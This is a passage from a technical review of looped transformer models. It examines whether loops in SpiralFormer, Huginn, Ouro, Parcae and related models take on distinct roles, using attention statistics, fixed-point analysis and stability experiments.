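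The shift makes the coarse loops slightly out of date. In the example, token 7 receives a summary of tokens 1 to 4 and learns nothing in this loop about tokens 5 and 6. At a resolution of 1/8, the summary that reaches a token ends between zero and seven tokens earlier, or 3.5 on average. So the first loop is poor at passing on very recent text, whatever its heads have learned. (By default the model also shifts the chunk boundaries by half a chunk. This evens out the work per token during text generation and barely affects quality.)

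Finally, the model combines the shifted update with its running state. The simplest method tested, Anchor, adds the update to the state that first entered the loop. The default is MeSH, a small memory from which each loop reads a learned mixture of earlier results.

Because the early loops process shortened sequences, four loops use slightly less compute than two at full resolution. The eight shared layers do work equivalent to $8 \times (\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2} + 1) = 15$ full-length layer runs, against 16 for two ordinary loops. Yu and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on 250 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. The table gives the 410M results relevant to loop roles. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is averaged over nine tasks with no worked examples in the prompt.

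| Model | Resolutions | Pile perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 24 layers | no loop | 9.07 | 43.9 |
| Looped at full resolution, with MeSH | 1, 1 | 9.09 | 44.1 |
| SpiralFormer (default) | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 9.00 | 44.3 |
| SpiralFormer, fixed pooling and spreading | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 9.03 | 44.0 |
| SpiralFormer, Anchor in place of MeSH | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 9.13 | 43.9 |
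| SpiralFormer, order reversed | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 9.24 | 43.6 |

The default model beats the ordinary transformer with a third fewer non-embedding parameters and about 10 percent less computation. The gaps are small and the figures are single values without error bars, so a difference like that between 9.00 and 9.03 means little. The design also seems to work well at larger sizes. In the 1.4B class, the same schedule reaches a perplexity of 7.30, against 7.39 for two full-resolution loops with MeSH.

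### What the attention statistics showed

To see whether the loops had taken on different roles, Yu and colleagues ran the 410M model on 500 held-out sequences from the Pile. At each loop, they computed key-marginal entropy (how evenly attention falls across the keys) and Local Attention Mass (how much attention falls just before the query) for every head in the shared block. They averaged each statistic over the sequences and compared the distributions across loops. Both statistics use the loop's own slots rather than the original tokens.

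The main plots cover only "dynamic" heads, which for each statistic are the 40 percent of heads with the largest difference between their highest and lowest values over the four loops. Among these heads, entropy fell and local mass rose as the resolution increased. Yu and colleagues interpret this as broad, global reading in the coarse loops followed by selective, local refinement in the fine ones.

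Ranking the heads separately for each of the two statistics picked out different heads. The heads that became more selective are therefore not always the ones that became more local, and the description of late loops as "selective and local" partly combines changes in different heads.

They repeated the measurements on the model with two full-resolution loops and found much weaker, less systematic shifts. They take this as a sign that the pattern depends on changing the resolution and doesn't come from looping alone.

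### What an unchanged head would show

To interpret these results, we need to know what values the statistics would take if the heads did not change. The paper doesn't give this baseline, but the definitions are simple enough for us to calculate it directly.

The window for local mass is 32 slots multiplied by the resolution, so it covers 4, 8, 16 and 32 slots in the four loops. It always spans 32 tokens, whether as 4 slots of 8 tokens or 32 slots of one token. But the shared block operates only on slots, and the window grows eightfold when measured in slots.

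Consider a head whose attention decays geometrically with distance. It gives a weight of $\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{d-1}$ to the slot $d$ places back, so its mean distance is 8 slots. The weight that falls inside a window of $M$ slots is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{M} .$$

If the head does this at every loop, its local mass is 0.41, 0.66, 0.88 and 0.99. It appears to change from a mostly long-range head into an almost entirely local one, even though its behavior is the same at every loop.

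The next table gives the same calculation for other heads. The first four rows are for a query far enough into the text that the head's whole pattern fits, and the last row is an average over all queries in a 4,096-token text.

| Head | 1/8 (window 4) | 1/4 (window 8) | 1/2 (window 16) | 1 (window 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance 2 slots | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance 8 slots | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
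| Mean distance 32 slots | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean distance 64 tokens | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Even over all visible slots | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The measured values hardly change for heads with a very short or unlimited reach, but rise steeply for heads in between. So a block of unchanged heads would also appear to have a group of "dynamic" heads, simply because its heads differ in reach.

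Local mass stays flat only if the head keeps the same reach in tokens (fourth row), which means reaching back 8 slots in the first loop, then 16, 32 and 64 in later loops. A flat curve would therefore have been evidence that the shared block behaves differently at different loops, while we would expect a rising curve from heads that keep doing the same thing.

There is also some reason to expect a head's reach, measured in slots, to stay the same across resolutions. SpiralFormer uses rotary position embeddings, which make the match between a query and a key depend on how many positions separate them. If the block numbers its slots consecutively, as seems likely, a head that has learned to attend mainly at a certain distance will tend to attend the same number of slots away at every resolution.

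A second effect pushes local mass in the same direction, because the statistic leaves out attention from a position to itself. At full resolution this removes one token, but at a resolution of 1/8 it removes a slot that holds eight. Two heads that each read eight very recent tokens can therefore have very different local masses. At full resolution, a head that reads the current token and the seven before it evenly has a local mass of $7/8 = 0.88$. In the first loop, at 1/8 resolution, a head that covers one whole eight-token chunk reads only its own slot, so its local mass is 0.

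### Entropy and sequence length

The entropy results have a similar problem, because normalised entropy divides by the logarithm of the number of slots, and that number grows from 512 to 4,096. Suppose 30 percent of a head's total attention always goes to a single sink token and the rest falls evenly on the other keys. For a sequence of $L$ slots, the normalised entropy is close to

$$0.7 + \frac{0.61}{\ln L} ,$$

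where 0.61 is the entropy, in natural units, of the 30/70 split. This gives 0.80 in the first loop and 0.77 in the last. Here the unchanged head seems to grow slightly more selective. The effect is small, and it shrinks further (from 0.75 to 0.74) if the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over the tokens each query can see, which favours early tokens. On its own, a sink could not explain a large fall in entropy.

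A larger fall can come from a head that reads a fixed number of places. Suppose a head divides its attention equally among 100 important words, spaced widely enough that each falls in a different chunk. Its entropy before normalisation is $\ln 100$ at every loop. After normalisation it is 0.74, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55, because the sequence gets longer. One can reasonably call this more selective, since 100 is a smaller fraction of 4,096 than of 512, but the head reads the same 100 places each time.

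These calculations also fit the result from the full-resolution model. Both of its loops have the same number of slots and the same window, so unchanged heads would show no shift. We would therefore expect the contrast that Yu and colleagues found between the two models whether resolution affected the block's behaviour or only the measurements.

### What survives the calculation

The shift towards local text is still real. A head with a mean distance of 8 slots in every loop draws on text about 64 tokens back in the first loop, then 32, 16 and finally 8. If "a different role" means only that each loop brings in context from a different distance, changing the resolution is a straightforward way to get it.

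Functional specialisation requires more than running each loop at a different resolution. The geometric head performs the same operation on different inputs. The design alone could produce the whole coarse-to-fine pattern, even if the block learned only one operation that is useful at every scale.

The calculations don't rule out a large change in SpiralFormer's heads, but the published statistics can't separate such a change from the effect of the longer sequence. An easy check would be to measure local mass with the same number of slots at every loop. With a window of 4 throughout, the geometric head would score 0.41 in all four loops, so any rise would have to come from the heads. Reporting each head's mean attention distance in both slots and tokens would also help.

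### Selected heads and a two-loop control

Selecting the heads that change most makes any change look bigger. Yu and colleagues raise this concern and address it by plotting the same distributions for all heads in the shared block. Entropy still falls and local mass still rises, but by less. They conclude that the changing resolution, not their choice of heads, produces the pattern throughout the block.

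The first half of that conclusion goes too far, but the reply does address the selection problem. Choosing heads by the size of their change doesn't favour either direction, so random changes would have produced about as many rises as falls. A consistent trend across all heads must have a systematic cause. But a window that grows in slots is also a systematic cause, and it affects every head with a medium reach, selected or not.

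The comparison with the full-resolution model has a separate weakness, because that model has two loops and SpiralFormer has four. The range (highest minus lowest) of four random values tends to be larger than the range of two. For draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations with two values and 2.06 with four, according to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. If heads in both models varied in this way from loop to loop, with the same standard deviation, the average range would still be 1.8 times as large in SpiralFormer.

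Sampling error is unlikely to be the main source of such drift, since each value is an average over 500 sequences. But a head's statistics can differ between loops for many reasons unrelated to any role, and such differences have more chances to appear with four loops than with two.

A "systematic" trend is also hard to identify with two loops, because a head's value can only go up or down between them. With four loops, a head's values in random order would fall at every step only once in 24 times, so a steady decline is some evidence of a trend. With two loops, a decline would happen by chance half the time.

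Yu and colleagues also map the size of each head's change by layer and head number, and say the map for the full-resolution model shows weaker and less structured specialisation. They rescale each map separately, so that its smallest change becomes 0 and its largest 1. A map whose largest change is 0.02 therefore covers the same range of colours as one whose largest change is 0.5. The maps can show where changes concentrate, but they can't show that one model changes less than another. Only the distributions, which keep their original scale, can support that claim.

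The two-loop model was a sensible comparison for quality, since it uses about as much compute as SpiralFormer. For the attention statistics, a better control would have four loops at one fixed resolution. This would match SpiralFormer's number of loops and keep the window and sequence length constant from loop to loop. Four full-resolution loops would use roughly twice as much compute as SpiralFormer in the shared block, but four loops at a resolution of 1/2 would use about the same amount.

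### Order, resolution and parameters of their own

In the default schedule, each loop runs at a higher resolution than the one before. If attention differs between the first and last loops, the cause could therefore be the resolution or the more processed hidden state that later loops receive. Early and late layers in an ordinary transformer also tend to attend differently, even though the resolution doesn't change.

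The model with the reversed schedule could separate the two explanations. If resolution drives the attention statistics, local mass should fall over its four loops, with the unchanged geometric head going from 0.99 to 0.41. If a loop's position in the sequence drives them, local mass should still rise. Yu and colleagues trained this model but report only its perplexity and task scores, not its attention statistics.

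Its scores show that order matters for quality. Reversing the schedule raised perplexity from 9.00 to 9.24, which is worse than the two-loop model at full resolution (9.09). The model might need global structure before it can refine details, but a simpler explanation is that the reversed order ends with an outdated update, which could hurt quality even if the loops had no distinct roles. In the default order, the last loop gives each token an update that includes the token itself and everything before it. In the reversed order, the last update comes from eight-token summaries that may be up to seven tokens out of date, and only four layers remain after that to make the prediction.

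SpiralFormer also doesn't share all its weights across loops. Each loop has its own scorer for pooling, its own router for spreading the output, and its own maps for reading from and writing to the MeSH memory. These add only about 0.1 million parameters to some 200 million in the layers, but they act on the shared block's input and output. They can give each loop a different mixture of information, and could even mark the hidden state in a way that identifies the loop to the block. If the block's attention changes between loops, these parts may be as much the cause as the resolution.

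Researchers have credited the maps for the MeSH memory with producing specialised loops even when the resolution never changes. *MeSH* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, examined a looped model with three full-resolution loops. Without MeSH, the first loop made nearly all of the change to the hidden state. With MeSH, all three loops made substantial changes, and the states after successive loops resembled each other less. The paper calls this functional specialisation, but it shows only that each loop changes the state by a similar amount, which one repeated operation could also do.

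In the SpiralFormer paper, Yu and colleagues compare attention in two models that both use MeSH, so MeSH alone can't explain why they differ. The shift in attention could still depend on MeSH and the changing resolution together. Probing the Anchor version would have shown whether it does, but the paper includes no attention maps for that version.

The loop-specific pooling weights also contribute very little to quality. In the table, the variant that replaces the learned scorer and router with a plain average and an equal split has a perplexity of 9.03, against 9.00. A model without these weights would have been a cleaner test for changes in the shared block. Yu and colleagues had already trained models that each remove one confound, but they report attention results only for the default model and the two-loop control.

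### Evidence from images

Two image models from late 2026 apply one shared block at several resolutions, and their experiments include some of the comparisons that SpiralFormer lacks. The first, *HistoLoop* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), predicts gene activity at many small spots on a stained slice of tumour tissue. It groups the spots into regions, runs the shared block on the regions, passes the result back to the spots, and repeats this four times with smaller regions each time.

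Liu and colleagues say the narrowing is part of the design. They set each region to attend to its 32 nearest neighbours at every step. As the regions get smaller, 32 neighbours cover less tissue, going from roughly 512 spots in the first step to 64 in the last.

As a control with the same number of loops, they also trained a version that takes all four steps at a single middle resolution. The full model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.480 with measured gene activity, over ten training runs on two splits of the data. The correlation was 0.457 with a single resolution and 0.463 with the order reversed. The standard deviations were 0.005 or less, so these differences are probably real. Removing the loop gave 0.381. Most of the loop's benefit therefore remained at a single resolution, but varying the resolution helped, and so did going from coarse to fine.

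In another variant, each step worked from the initial state of the spots, ignoring what earlier steps had found, and the model added up the results only at the end. It still reached 0.470. If the later steps were mainly refining what the coarse steps had worked out, accuracy should have dropped more. Much of the gain seems to come from having context at several scales, and only a small part from using the scales in sequence. These comparisons all concern prediction accuracy, and Liu and colleagues did not measure what the attention does at each step.

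The second model compresses images and reconstructs them. *LoopVAE* (Lu, 2026) uses one block of four layers at three image resolutions, with one, two and four passes. To test whether different scales need different weights, Lu trained versions that ran the same sequence of layers but shared fewer weights. One version had separate layers for each scale (12 in total) and another had separate layers for every pass (28 in total).

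The fully shared version scored best on two standard measures of how closely the reconstruction matches the original, while the version with 28 separate layers scored best on a third, which is designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. If the three scales required very different operations, the extra weights would probably have helped more consistently. But the shared block receives a signal that identifies the scale and the pass, so it could still have learned to act differently at each.

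Lu also intervened on a trained model by stopping the loop early at a given scale or skipping a single pass. Completing all the passes gave better reconstructions in the cases tested, so the later passes contribute. Some of them changed the hidden state very little but had a large effect on the final image, so the size of a loop's update, which the MeSH analysis uses to judge importance, can be a poor guide. Stopping early also produced pixel values outside the normal range, which suggests that part of the damage came from giving the later layers a kind of state that did not occur in training.

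The same kind of experiment would be informative in SpiralFormer, where skipping the 1/8 loop and skipping the 1/2 loop remove computation at different resolutions. Unequal effects would show that the model relies on some resolutions more than others, but not that the block itself works differently, because its input would differ too. Testing that would require keeping each loop's resolution fixed and changing the attention, for instance by preventing the heads in one loop from reading more than a few slots back. Yu and colleagues report no interventions on the trained model, so their evidence for specialised loops consists of the attention statistics and the comparisons of separately trained models.

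## When every loop sees the full sequence, do the loops differ or repeat one another?

SpiralFormer's attention became more local from loop to loop, but its sequence length changed too. Huginn-0125, Ouro, retrofitted Llama and Parcae run every loop on the full sequence, so their attention statistics can be compared directly across loops. In these models, the loops resemble each other much more than the layers within a loop do.

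Most of the evidence comes from Blayney and colleagues. They ran all four models on 256 random grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test set, giving each model the question followed by its worked solution. They recorded hidden states and attention patterns at every virtual layer. In some tests, they ran the models for far more loops than in training.

### Each layer settles into its own state

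At a fixed point, another loop leaves the hidden state unchanged, but the state can still change inside the loop. Suppose the shared block consists of layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ and has reached a fixed point $h^*$:

$$B_k(\dots B_2(B_1(h^*))\dots) = h^* .$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides, and writing $y = B_1(h^*)$ for the state after the first layer, gives

$$B_1(B_k(\dots B_2(y)\dots)) = y .$$

So $y$ is also a fixed point of the loop that starts at layer 2 and ends with layer 1. The same reasoning gives a fixed point for a loop starting at any of the remaining layers. These $k$ states can differ, so the hidden state can follow the same closed path on every loop. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point.

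They looked for such cycles by treating the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point and measuring how far each layer was from it at each earlier loop. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae approached it quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

The states of a few tokens in Huginn never settle and instead circle or slide steadily in one direction. This happened to about 0.02 percent of tokens in the GSM8K test set, and to 0.14 percent when a long persona description preceded the problem. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates mean little, but such tokens were rare at every threshold they tried.

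In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same settling in Huginn while studying how to compress its cache, which stores the keys and values that later tokens read. Huginn keeps a separate cache for each loop, and their measure of the change from one loop's cache to the next fell steadily from 0.54 to 0.014 over 32 loops.

### Why attention settles when the state does

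Let $X_t$ be the input to one layer's attention at loop $t$, with one row per token, and let $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ combine a head's query and key weights. The head's scores, before softmax, are $X_t M X_t^\top / \sqrt{d}$. If the input has changed by $\Delta = X_t - X_{t-1}$ since the previous loop, the scores have changed by

$$\frac{\Delta M X_t^\top + X_{t-1} M \Delta^\top}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Both terms contain $\Delta$. If the norm of $X$ never exceeds $B$ and the norm of $M$ is $\kappa$, each term is at most $B\kappa\|\Delta\|/\sqrt{d}$. Softmax then changes the weights by at most half as much as the scores changed, which gives the bound that Blayney and colleagues prove:

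$$\|\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}} \, \|X_t - X_{t-1}\| .$$

As the state stops changing, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the attention pattern must stop changing too. This argument requires shared weights, because $M$ must be the same at both loops. Two layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights, so they can attend quite differently even to the same input.

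The bound only works in one direction, since attention can stay the same while the state changes, for instance in directions that $M$ zeroes out. The bound can also be very loose, because $B$ covers the vectors of all tokens together and may be large. It guarantees that attention eventually settles, but we can't use it to predict how similar attention will be at loops 2 and 3.

Blayney and colleagues measured the Frobenius distance between the attention patterns of every pair of virtual layers over eight loops. In all four models, a layer's pattern was closest to the same layer's pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, which has no fixed point to approach. Ouro's steps get smaller from loop to loop, but shrinking steps need not converge. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually cover any distance. Neighbouring loops can therefore look nearly identical while the state drifts a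 long way over a hundred loops.

Some of this resemblance comes from sharing weights. A head whose weights strongly favour the previous token will probably attend to it in almost any state. But a shared block could in principle switch between very different behaviours depending on the state, as the two-branch pseudocode did, and the average attention patterns in these models show no sign of this.

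### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. With input injection, the hidden state reached a fixed point under most arrangements of normalisation (the steps that rescale it), but it never did without injection. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection added.

A linear approximation explains part of this. Following Prairie and colleagues, Blayney and colleagues write the loop as

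$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e) ,$$

where $A$ carries over the old state, $B$ is now the matrix that brings in the encoded input $e$, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore $R$, the state settles only if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without input injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. In three trained retrofitted models it was between 0.45 and 0.52. The approximation does not hold for Ouro or Huginn, because both normalise the state itself.

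*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if a loop shrinks small differences near its fixed point, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. In Ouro, the text enters only through the starting state, so a version of Ouro that settled this way would gradually lose the details of its input, though it could still preserve some information by sending different texts to different fixed points. Input injection avoids this problem.

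The random models also show that cosine similarity can wrongly suggest convergence. In one design without injection, the hidden state grew without limit. Each loop's contribution became a smaller fraction of the total, so the state's direction barely changed and its cosine similarity to its approximate fixed point was high.

### A cycle of stages in every loop

Earlier research divides the layers of ordinary transformers into "stages of inference". Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens. Middle layers, which Blayney and colleagues call the embedding stage, produce the representations most useful for other tasks. Late layers refine the next-token prediction. A looped model could spread these stages over its loops, with the first loop mixing information between tokens and the last refining the prediction.

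By contrast, the Mixing Score, which measures how widely tokens spread their attention, rises and falls in much the same way during each loop of retrofitted Llama, and each layer soon settles at its own value. It is mainly the layers that specialise, and each loop repeats the same differences between them.

Blayney and colleagues then compared the sequence of scores in each loop with the sequence in an ordinary model. The table gives the correlation for each looped model, averaged over its loops.

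| Looped model | Ordinary model for comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae of the same size, trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 |

They conclude that each loop tends to mirror the full depth of an ordinary model. The evidence for this is weaker than the first two correlations suggest. Each comparison covers the layers before the loop, one pass through the loop, and the layers after it. In retrofitted Llama, 8 of those 14 layers are outside the loop, and all 14 came from the original Llama. Its loop repeats only the middle stages, as Blayney and colleagues note. Only Ouro puts its whole stack in the loop, and its match is moderate (0.64 in the first loop).

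In the larger Ouro model, each half of the loop resembles Llama's full sequence of stages. Inheritance explains this too, because the developers made the model's 48 layers by duplicating the smaller model's 24.

Ouro's training could also push each loop to act like a complete model, because it rewards good predictions after every loop. To test this, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with four loops and scored only the final prediction. The models still developed a similar cycle of mixing within each loop, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation. However, these models were trained on only 3.7 billion tokens, and adding input injection made the early loops look less like an ordinary model.

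Huginn is the clear exception, with a mixing profile unlike that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to Huginn's normalisation after every layer, which prevents massive activations. These are a few extremely large values in the hidden state that help create attention sinks. To test this, they removed the massive activations from retrofitted Llama by setting the output of one early feed-forward network to zero. The retrofitted model's mixing profile then no longer resembled Llama's. This supports their explanation, but a stronger test would also have disabled a different feed-forward network, since any damage that early could disrupt the later layers.

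### Repeated contributions and swapped layers

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found a similar cycle with a statistic that accounts for value vectors. They divided the length of each layer's attention output by the length of the hidden state it is added to. This avoids one weakness of the Mixing Score, which can't distinguish an active head from a dormant one.

Researchers trained two looped models with 24 virtual layers each. The first runs a block of four layers six times and has no other layers. The second runs four layers once, loops another four layers four times, and finishes with four more. In both models, the size of the attention contribution rose and fell with a period of four layers, while an ordinary 24-layer model showed no such cycle.

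They also removed each layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time. In every group of four layers, one "aggregation" layer depended directly on most of the layers before it. This looks like a distinct job, and the layer at the same position in the block does it in each loop.

Shared weights alone would produce some periodicity, since a layer that tends to make large updates will make them whenever it runs. But Kapl and colleagues found the same four-layer cycle in a model with no shared weights. They trained it by starting with a shallow network and repeatedly copying middle layers to make it deeper, and the copies could then change independently. So the cycle can persist without shared weights, although the copies started out identical.

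Finally, they swapped layers in the middle of each model and measured how much performance dropped on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and working out the values of variables. Swapping even a single layer hurt the fully looped model far more than it hurt the ordinary model, the model grown by copying, or the model with separate layers at both ends. The fully looped model's strong dependence on layer order fits with its layers having different jobs.

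The swap can't show whether the loops have different jobs. Swapping layer 2 of one loop with layer 2 of the next would change nothing, because they share weights. The fully looped model's fragility may also have more to do with its lack of separate entry and exit layers, since the same four layers have to take in the text, process it and prepare the prediction.

### What probes and the output head recover

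Blayney and colleagues looked for the later stages with two measurements on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The first was the linear probe described earlier, which picks out the right answer from the hidden state. The second was the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output head to an intermediate state. The logit lens required no training, because they scored each answer by the probability it gave to the answer's words.

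Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end of the block, which is broadly the order found in ordinary models.

In Ouro's later loops, however, logit-lens accuracy fell over the early layers and recovered over the late ones. Ouro has no layers after the loop, so each loop has to end in a state that the output head can decode. The early layers of the next loop then convert that state back into a form suited to further processing, which undoes part of the refinement. The dip means that the output head can't decode the answer from the state at that point, not that Ouro has lost the answer.

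Huginn's probe accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 10 loops and then levelled off. This is a real difference between loops, but a single repeated operation such as Newton's method could produce the same kind of curve.

Later loops didn't make predictions more confident, either. Blayney and colleagues measured the entropy of the logit-lens predictions and found no meaningful fall from loop to loop in any of the four models.

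### Beyond the trained number of loops

If the state has reached a fixed point, more loops should change little. Retrofitted Llama's cycle of mixing stayed constant no matter how many loops it ran. But Ouro was trained with four loops, and when Blayney and colleagues ran it for more, its cycle drifted further and further from the trained pattern.

Performance follows a similar pattern. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro-1.4B for six loops and measured how accurately it predicted each next token in maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.580 over the two extra loops, the fifth and sixth. Huginn improved over the first 8 to 10 loops and then stayed level.

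Ouro and Huginn differ in many ways besides stability, so Blayney and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took the smallest Parcae model, with 140 million parameters, and replaced the matrix $A$ with a single number $\rho$, which sets how much of the old state each loop carries over. They trained versions with $\rho$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using about 8 loops on average and at most 16. They then ran these models for up to 128 loops.

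To see why $\rho$ matters, suppose every loop added the same vector $u$, so that the state followed $h_{t+1} = \rho h_t + u$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the state would level off at $u/(1 - 0.25) = 1.33u$. With $\rho = 1$, it would reach $16u$ after 16 loops and $128u$ after 128, far outside the range the layers were trained on.

The trained models behaved much like this. At $\rho = 1.0$, the hidden state kept growing, perplexity got worse beyond the trained range and the mixing cycle drifted. At $\rho = 0.25$, all three stayed stable. This is good evidence that the carry-over affects stability, but it doesn't show that drifting attention causes the worse predictions, because the growing state could cause both.

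The number $\rho$ also doesn't fully describe a loop's stability, because the attention and feed-forward layers depend on the old state too. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the spectral radius of the complete loop is generally larger than that of the carry-over alone. A model with $\rho$ below 1 can therefore still be unstable.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports that the performance of looped models often peaks at some number of loops and then collapses with more, but it also finds a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in existing designs. The paper proposes a training method that penalises instability while varying the number of loops at random.

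### Slow convergence or chaos?

Comparing states or attention patterns can show that two loops are alike, but not how the states will change if the model keeps looping. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* (ICML 2026) argues that such comparisons can't distinguish between slow convergence, marginal stability (where small differences neither grow nor shrink) and chaos.

A Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures what happens to a tiny difference between two states. After $T$ loops, a difference of size $\delta$ has become roughly

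$$\delta\, e^{\lambda T} .$$

Differences shrink when the exponent is negative and grow when it is positive. A hidden state has many dimensions, so it has a spectrum of exponents.

Suppose one loop shrinks differences by 5 percent on each pass and another increases them by 5 percent. After four passes, the differences are 0.81 and 1.22 times their original size, changes that are easy to miss. After 128 passes, the differences in the first have shrunk to about 0.001 times their original size, while those in the second have grown about 500-fold. These rates are illustrative, but they show why long-run behaviour is hard to predict from four similar-looking passes.

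In the Lyapunov analysis, Huginn converges in all dimensions, while Ouro-1.4B is mildly chaotic. Ouro's chaos agrees with the drift that Blayney and colleagues saw and rules out very slow convergence as an explanation for it, at least over the loops measured. In eight checkpoints from Huginn's training, convergence appeared early and persisted.

The analysis also traced the exponents to individual parts of each model. Both models contain parts that strongly expand differences and others that compress them, and the two effects nearly cancel. In Huginn, the cancellation occurs between the component that injects the input and the first layer of the loop. In Ouro, it is spread over 25 sublayers. Layers can therefore have opposite effects within a loop even when successive loops look almost the same.

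### When settling looks like a new role

A model that starts away from its fixed point has to change over its first few loops, and its attention will usually change too. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a head can read one nearby token and one distant token. The state is a single number $h$ that starts at 0 and moves half the remaining distance to 1 on every loop. The nearby token's score is $4h$ and the distant token's is 0.

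| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State $h$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Weight on the nearby token | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Every loop performs the same operation, moving the state halfway to its final value, even though this head attends broadly in the first loop and locally afterwards. Convergence alone can make a statistic change over the first few loops and then level off, so that pattern is not enough to establish a new role.

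Olszowiec and colleagues checked individual attention heads for changes of role, which the averages in Blayney and colleagues' work could have hidden. They studied eight looped language models, including four versions of Ouro. For each head in the last layer of the loop, they computed a "fingerprint" of eight attention statistics, such as the weight on the first token, the weight on the previous token and the average attention distance. They then divided the distance a head's fingerprint moved between loops by the distance between different heads' fingerprints. A ratio of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and a ratio of 1 means the head differs between loops as much as it differs from other heads.

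The ratio ranged from 0.02 in a retrofitted OLMo model to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and subtracting this shared part cut Ouro's ratio to 0.24. Most of the visible change in Ouro came between loops 1 and 2, when almost every head's attention to the first token jumped from near zero to its final level. This jump is an attention sink forming, so it isn't a sign that the heads have started to attend to distant text for its content.

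The heads changed more when the state's updates were larger (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99). This is consistent with settling but doesn't prove it, because under shared weights a change of role would also require the state to change. In Ouro, the movement left after subtracting the common part was nearly identical on every prompt, so there may be a small, consistent adjustment that depends on the loop. The test also covered only one layer per model and averaged over tokens, so it could have missed role changes elsewhere.

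Another of their measurements shows a larger difference between loops. They gave the models a passage that stated the answer to a question, followed by the question, and measured how much the last token attended to the answer. At loop 1, no model gave the answer more weight than uniform attention would. Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer then rose from 0.12 to about 2 times the uniform level within two loops, and Huginn's reached a similar level more gradually. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo model stayed near the uniform level throughout.

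In Ouro and Huginn, the later loops do more to retrieve the relevant fact, the reverse of a scheme in which early loops handle long-range structure and later ones handle local detail. But the heads may not have changed function between loops. The last token can only retrieve the answer once its state represents the question, which may take a loop or two.

The best evidence that different loops play different roles comes from an image model. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a model that runs a single layer 12 times. It classified images almost as accurately as an ordinary 12-layer model (77.9 against 78.9 percent). Its attention located the main object best around the middle loops, then less well in later loops, while classification accuracy kept rising. This rise and fall is harder to explain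 as the model settling toward a fixed point than a levelling-off would be, although a system can overshoot before it settles.

Byra and colleagues also estimated how strongly the classification loss depended on different directions in the shared weight matrices at each step. The important directions changed considerably across steps for the token that collects information for the final classification, especially in the feed-forward network around steps 8 and 9. They changed much less for the tokens that represent image patches.

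The image model may differ from the language models because its looped block has only one layer. Any stages then have to be spread across loops, whereas Ouro's 24 layers can fit a full set of stages into one loop. But the image model also lacks input injection, as does Ouro-1.4B, whose heads moved most among the language models. An experiment that varied block length and input injection separately could show which matters.

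## Can one shared block learn two roles when it can tell two updates apart?

In the language models above, only the hidden state differs from loop to loop, and the loops mostly resemble one another. Shen and colleagues study a small transformer with two kinds of update, one with the puzzle in its input and one without. One kind attends more locally than the other. But when they restricted what each could attend to, the update with more global attention depended most on nearby cells, at least on Sudoku.

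### From two networks to one

The design comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). HRM keeps two hidden states, a high-level $z_H$ and a low-level $z_L$, and updates each with its own network. The low-level network runs several times for each run of the high-level one. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the brain and intended the high-level network to do slow, abstract planning and the low-level one to do fast, detailed computation.

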